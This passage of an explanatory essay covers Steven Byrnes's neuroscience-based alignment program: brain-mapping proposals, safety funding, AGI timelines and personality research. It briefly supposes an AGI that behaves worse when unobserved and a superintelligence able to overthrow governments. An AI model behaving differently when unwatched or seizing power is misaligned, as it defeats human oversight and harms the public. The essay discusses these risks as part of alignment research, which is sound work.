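In Asterisk, Marblestone writes that testing and refining Byrnes's theory would require brain-mapping megaprojects and new research groups, and would still take more than a few years. He and Payne have proposed one such megaproject, asking the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose animals with very different social lives. Prairie voles are monogamous, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies.

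In the first year, the team would image a pilot volume of ten cubic millimeters, about the volume of a mouse hypothalamus. If the team used the hypothalamus for its pilot, researchers studying social instincts could start searching the images after that year. In the second year, the team would produce a complete connectome of the male mouse, labeled with cell types and major transmitters. It would label the reward circuits in the third year, add three more species in the fourth, and finish the data in the fifth.

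That schedule is ambitious, since the pilot volume is about 1,000 times larger than the sample E11 Bio used to test its barcodes in 2025. Payne leads E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded the organization that started it, so both know the technology well and have a stake in it. In a 2023 comment on Byrnes's post, a software engineer from a Princeton connectomics lab called mapping a whole mouse brain in roughly a decade "somewhat optimistic". Byrnes replied that barcodes might change this. The plan also has a weakness in common with the fly maps, which is that it includes only one brain of each kind.

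Marblestone and Payne argue that a university lab can't direct dozens of engineers toward a single five-year goal, because its members need to win grants and earn tenure. Companies have little reason to pay for a map that anyone can use for free. The proposal is therefore a temporary nonprofit that hires a full-time team and winds down when the maps are finished.

### People and money

Byrnes cites a tally of data through 2024 that put worldwide spending on AGI safety at about $150 million a year, including the safety teams at AI companies. He says almost all of it goes to language models and governance. Technical alignment research unrelated to language models probably gets well under 1%, or less than $1.5 million a year. At $200,000 per person, that would pay for at most seven people. The ten-group estimate is $8 million a year for five years, more than five times as much per year.

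Totals like this depend on what counts as safety research. Some people would include everything Anthropic spends, which Byrnes puts at $5 billion a year and rising, while others would say Anthropic makes the world less safe.

Research on language models has far more people and money. The Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on emergent misalignment alone, the tendency of some language models to misbehave generally after training on one narrow antisocial task. Britain's AI Security Institute says total funding for the Alignment Project, its international funding program, had reached £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants.

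The Astera Institute and Jed McCaleb have supported Byrnes's work on his program since August 2022, but his attention is now divided. He published 19 posts from January to August 2026. Four have "LLM" (large language model) in the title, and only one mentions human social drives. He calls his time away from neuroscience a hiatus and has published parts of his neuroscience to-do list in case others want to take something on.

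Neuroscience has much larger budgets, and some of that money already helps the program. The loneliness study and the cell-type atlases didn't need funding from people worried about AGI. But a neuroscience funder has no particular reason to choose the ten groups Byrnes needs. He also warns researchers against reshaping a safety project to suit a funder with other goals. He tried this early on, and concluded that blogging in his spare time, with a full-time job and two young children, was far more useful than the best compromise project he could find.

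### How much time is left

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that the kind of AI he worries about is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but adds that nobody really knows.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two". In November 2026, he predicted that AIs would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. He changed his mind largely because AI went from making addition errors to solving famous mathematics problems in about three years. He thinks AI research similarly has many easy discoveries that someone persistent enough could find.

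Other forecasts from the same month vary widely. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

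Suppose the circuit studies began in January 2027 with full funding:

| Scope and pace | Finished by |
|---|---|
| Ten groups, with automation | Late 2029 |
| Ten groups, today's pace | End of 2031 |
| All groups, with automation | Mid-2043 |
| All groups, today's pace | End of 2056 |

If Patel is right, only the most optimistic version would finish in time, with almost no time left to turn a circuit into a reward function. By Erdil's median date, researchers could have finished the ten groups and spent eight years or more applying the results. A full survey at today's pace would finish after even the latest date in Byrnes's range. Researchers therefore have to bet on a small part of the brain, and Byrnes's circuit can help them choose that part even if many of the circuit's details are wrong.

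AIs as good as the best experts in every field, including neuroscience, could finish the program, but people would first have to trust them with the problem the program is meant to solve. The AIs would also have to wait for the results of experiments on mice.

### Could language models make the program irrelevant?

Patel and Erdil are forecasting powerful AI of any kind, which might not resemble a brain. Marblestone concedes that if large language models can become AGI without brain-like learning, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety".

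That possibility looks much more serious in late 2026 than it did when Byrnes began. That year, an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar award. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes had used another famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, to argue that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time despite huge rewards for finding it. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November 2026.

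Byrnes doesn't think language models will reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". In December 2025, he joked that they hadn't plateaued yet, "but any day now, right?" He has since withdrawn the word "plateau". In a June 2026 note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he compares language models to chess engines, which improve with every version but won't take over the world. He now says language models may keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter enormously.

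This version is harder to refute, because any new success can go on the list of things language models are good at. But Byrnes has made at least one prediction that a new success could prove wrong. He doesn't expect language models ever to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

He keeps many of his reasons private because he thinks they could help someone build AGI sooner. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) gives one that he has published. In one reader's summary, a model that imitates text learns something from every token, or piece of a word, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn anything new. For example, a model gets 1,000 small corrections from imitating a 1,000-token solution, but only one from trying the problem itself and being told only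 whether it was right or wrong.

The argument shows that reinforcement learning is inefficient, but AI companies can afford a lot of inefficiency. The argument is more persuasive for goals like building a company, where an attempt takes years and nobody can check the result automatically.

Language models might also discover the better kind of AI themselves. Byrnes expects them to help with that research only in the way that earlier tools such as search engines and programming libraries have. The mathematical results make this comparison look weak, because search engines don't prove theorems. His better reply is that somebody will still have to choose a brain-like AGI's reward function, whoever or whatever invents it.

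Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* questions how different the next kind of AI has to be. It lists the main discoveries behind today's models, including neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. AGI might need a new idea and still build on most of these discoveries. If that idea is about as big an advance as step-by-step reasoning, the wait could be short.

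A hybrid of this kind wouldn't necessarily make the program irrelevant. Byrnes studies agents that plan and learn from reward, and he says it makes little difference to his safety work whether they also use deep neural networks. Marblestone and Payne go further and present their brain maps as a guide to designing rewards for today's leading AI systems. They don't explain how an engineer would use a map of a vole's brain to change a language model's training.

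Byrnes also makes an argument that holds even if he is probably wrong about language models. Since nobody knows what form AGI will take, he thinks the field should spread its effort across the possibilities. If there were only a 10% chance that AGI will be brain-like, and money were equally useful in either case, this kind of work would merit 10% of the alignment budget, but it gets less than 1%. The case for spending more now is weaker if brain-like AGI is far off, because some of the work could wait. But circuit studies are slow, so an early start matters more for them than for research done on computers.

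### Learning from differences between people

Some of the work needs no new brain maps. When a reader asked in 2022 how anyone would reverse-engineer social instincts, Byrnes listed theorizing, evaluating existing theories, studying existing data and running new experiments, of which only the last requires a laboratory.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says his next project will probably be about personality, including why some people sincerely seek the truth and others say what people want to hear. He compares the genes that set the strength of each drive to an AGI's source code, and an adult's character to the trained model. A programmer could use a theory connecting the two to work out which settings tend to produce an honest adult.

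This project would use the large literature on personality, but that literature may not contain what he needs. McNaughton (2020), in *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology*, says the field classifies patterns more than it explains their causes. A questionnaire can show that two people are equally kind without showing why. Suppose both score 10, but one person's score comes from 7 units of Sympathy Reward and 3 of Approval Reward, and the other's from 3 and 7. An AGI with the second person's settings might behave much worse than one with the first person's when nobody was watching.

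Comparing how much people help in public with how much they help anonymously would only partly separate the two drives, because people can find a secret good deed rewarding when they imagine others approving of it. This may be true of the neighbor who fixes Ana's bicycle.

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025) has a similar goal. It describes each drive as a "governor" that votes on what a person does, and proposes measuring how strong each governor is, for instance whether someone's fear is stronger than their thirst and by how much. This would be "the start of a true measure of personality". Byrnes likes the general subject but doesn't think the series got the details right.

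One reader warned Byrnes that so little research connects personality to genes or the brain that he might be starting from scratch. That is a real risk, but one person can begin the project immediately. A failure would waste months of work, whereas ten circuit studies would cost tens of millions of dollars. A success would not confirm the circuit itself, but it could show which drives vary between people, and so which cell groups are worth looking for first.

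### Could brain research bring AGI sooner?

Any research on how the brain works might also help someone build a brain-like AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Byrnes worries most about research on the cortex and other learning regions, which attract nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem, because it repeats similar circuitry throughout.

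He nonetheless supports connectomics, and expects maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem to help far more than maps of the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, and gives only indirect clues about how the animal learned it. Neuroscientists also already have a vast literature on the structure of the cortex, so he expects more maps of it to add little.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on better maps not revealing the cortex's learning rule. Researchers can limit that risk by mapping only the hypothalamus, but Marblestone and Payne's project would map whole brains, including the cortex, and publish everything.

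Research on innate drives isn't entirely safe either. A discovery about how the brain rewards curiosity could help people trying to build an AGI. Compassion and the wish for approval are safer subjects, because an AGI could probably be capable without them.

Byrnes says nearly every group he would describe as working toward brain-like AGI, including his colleagues at Astera, is committed to publishing its ideas and code promptly. Astera has a few staff who focus on safety, but he says the coworkers trying to build brain-like AGI don't all share his view of the danger.

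He expects very little warning before superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 more person-years of research. The smallest estimate for the circuit studies is 110 person-years. If both figures are even roughly right, researchers who wait for an impressive demonstration before studying social instincts will not finish in time.
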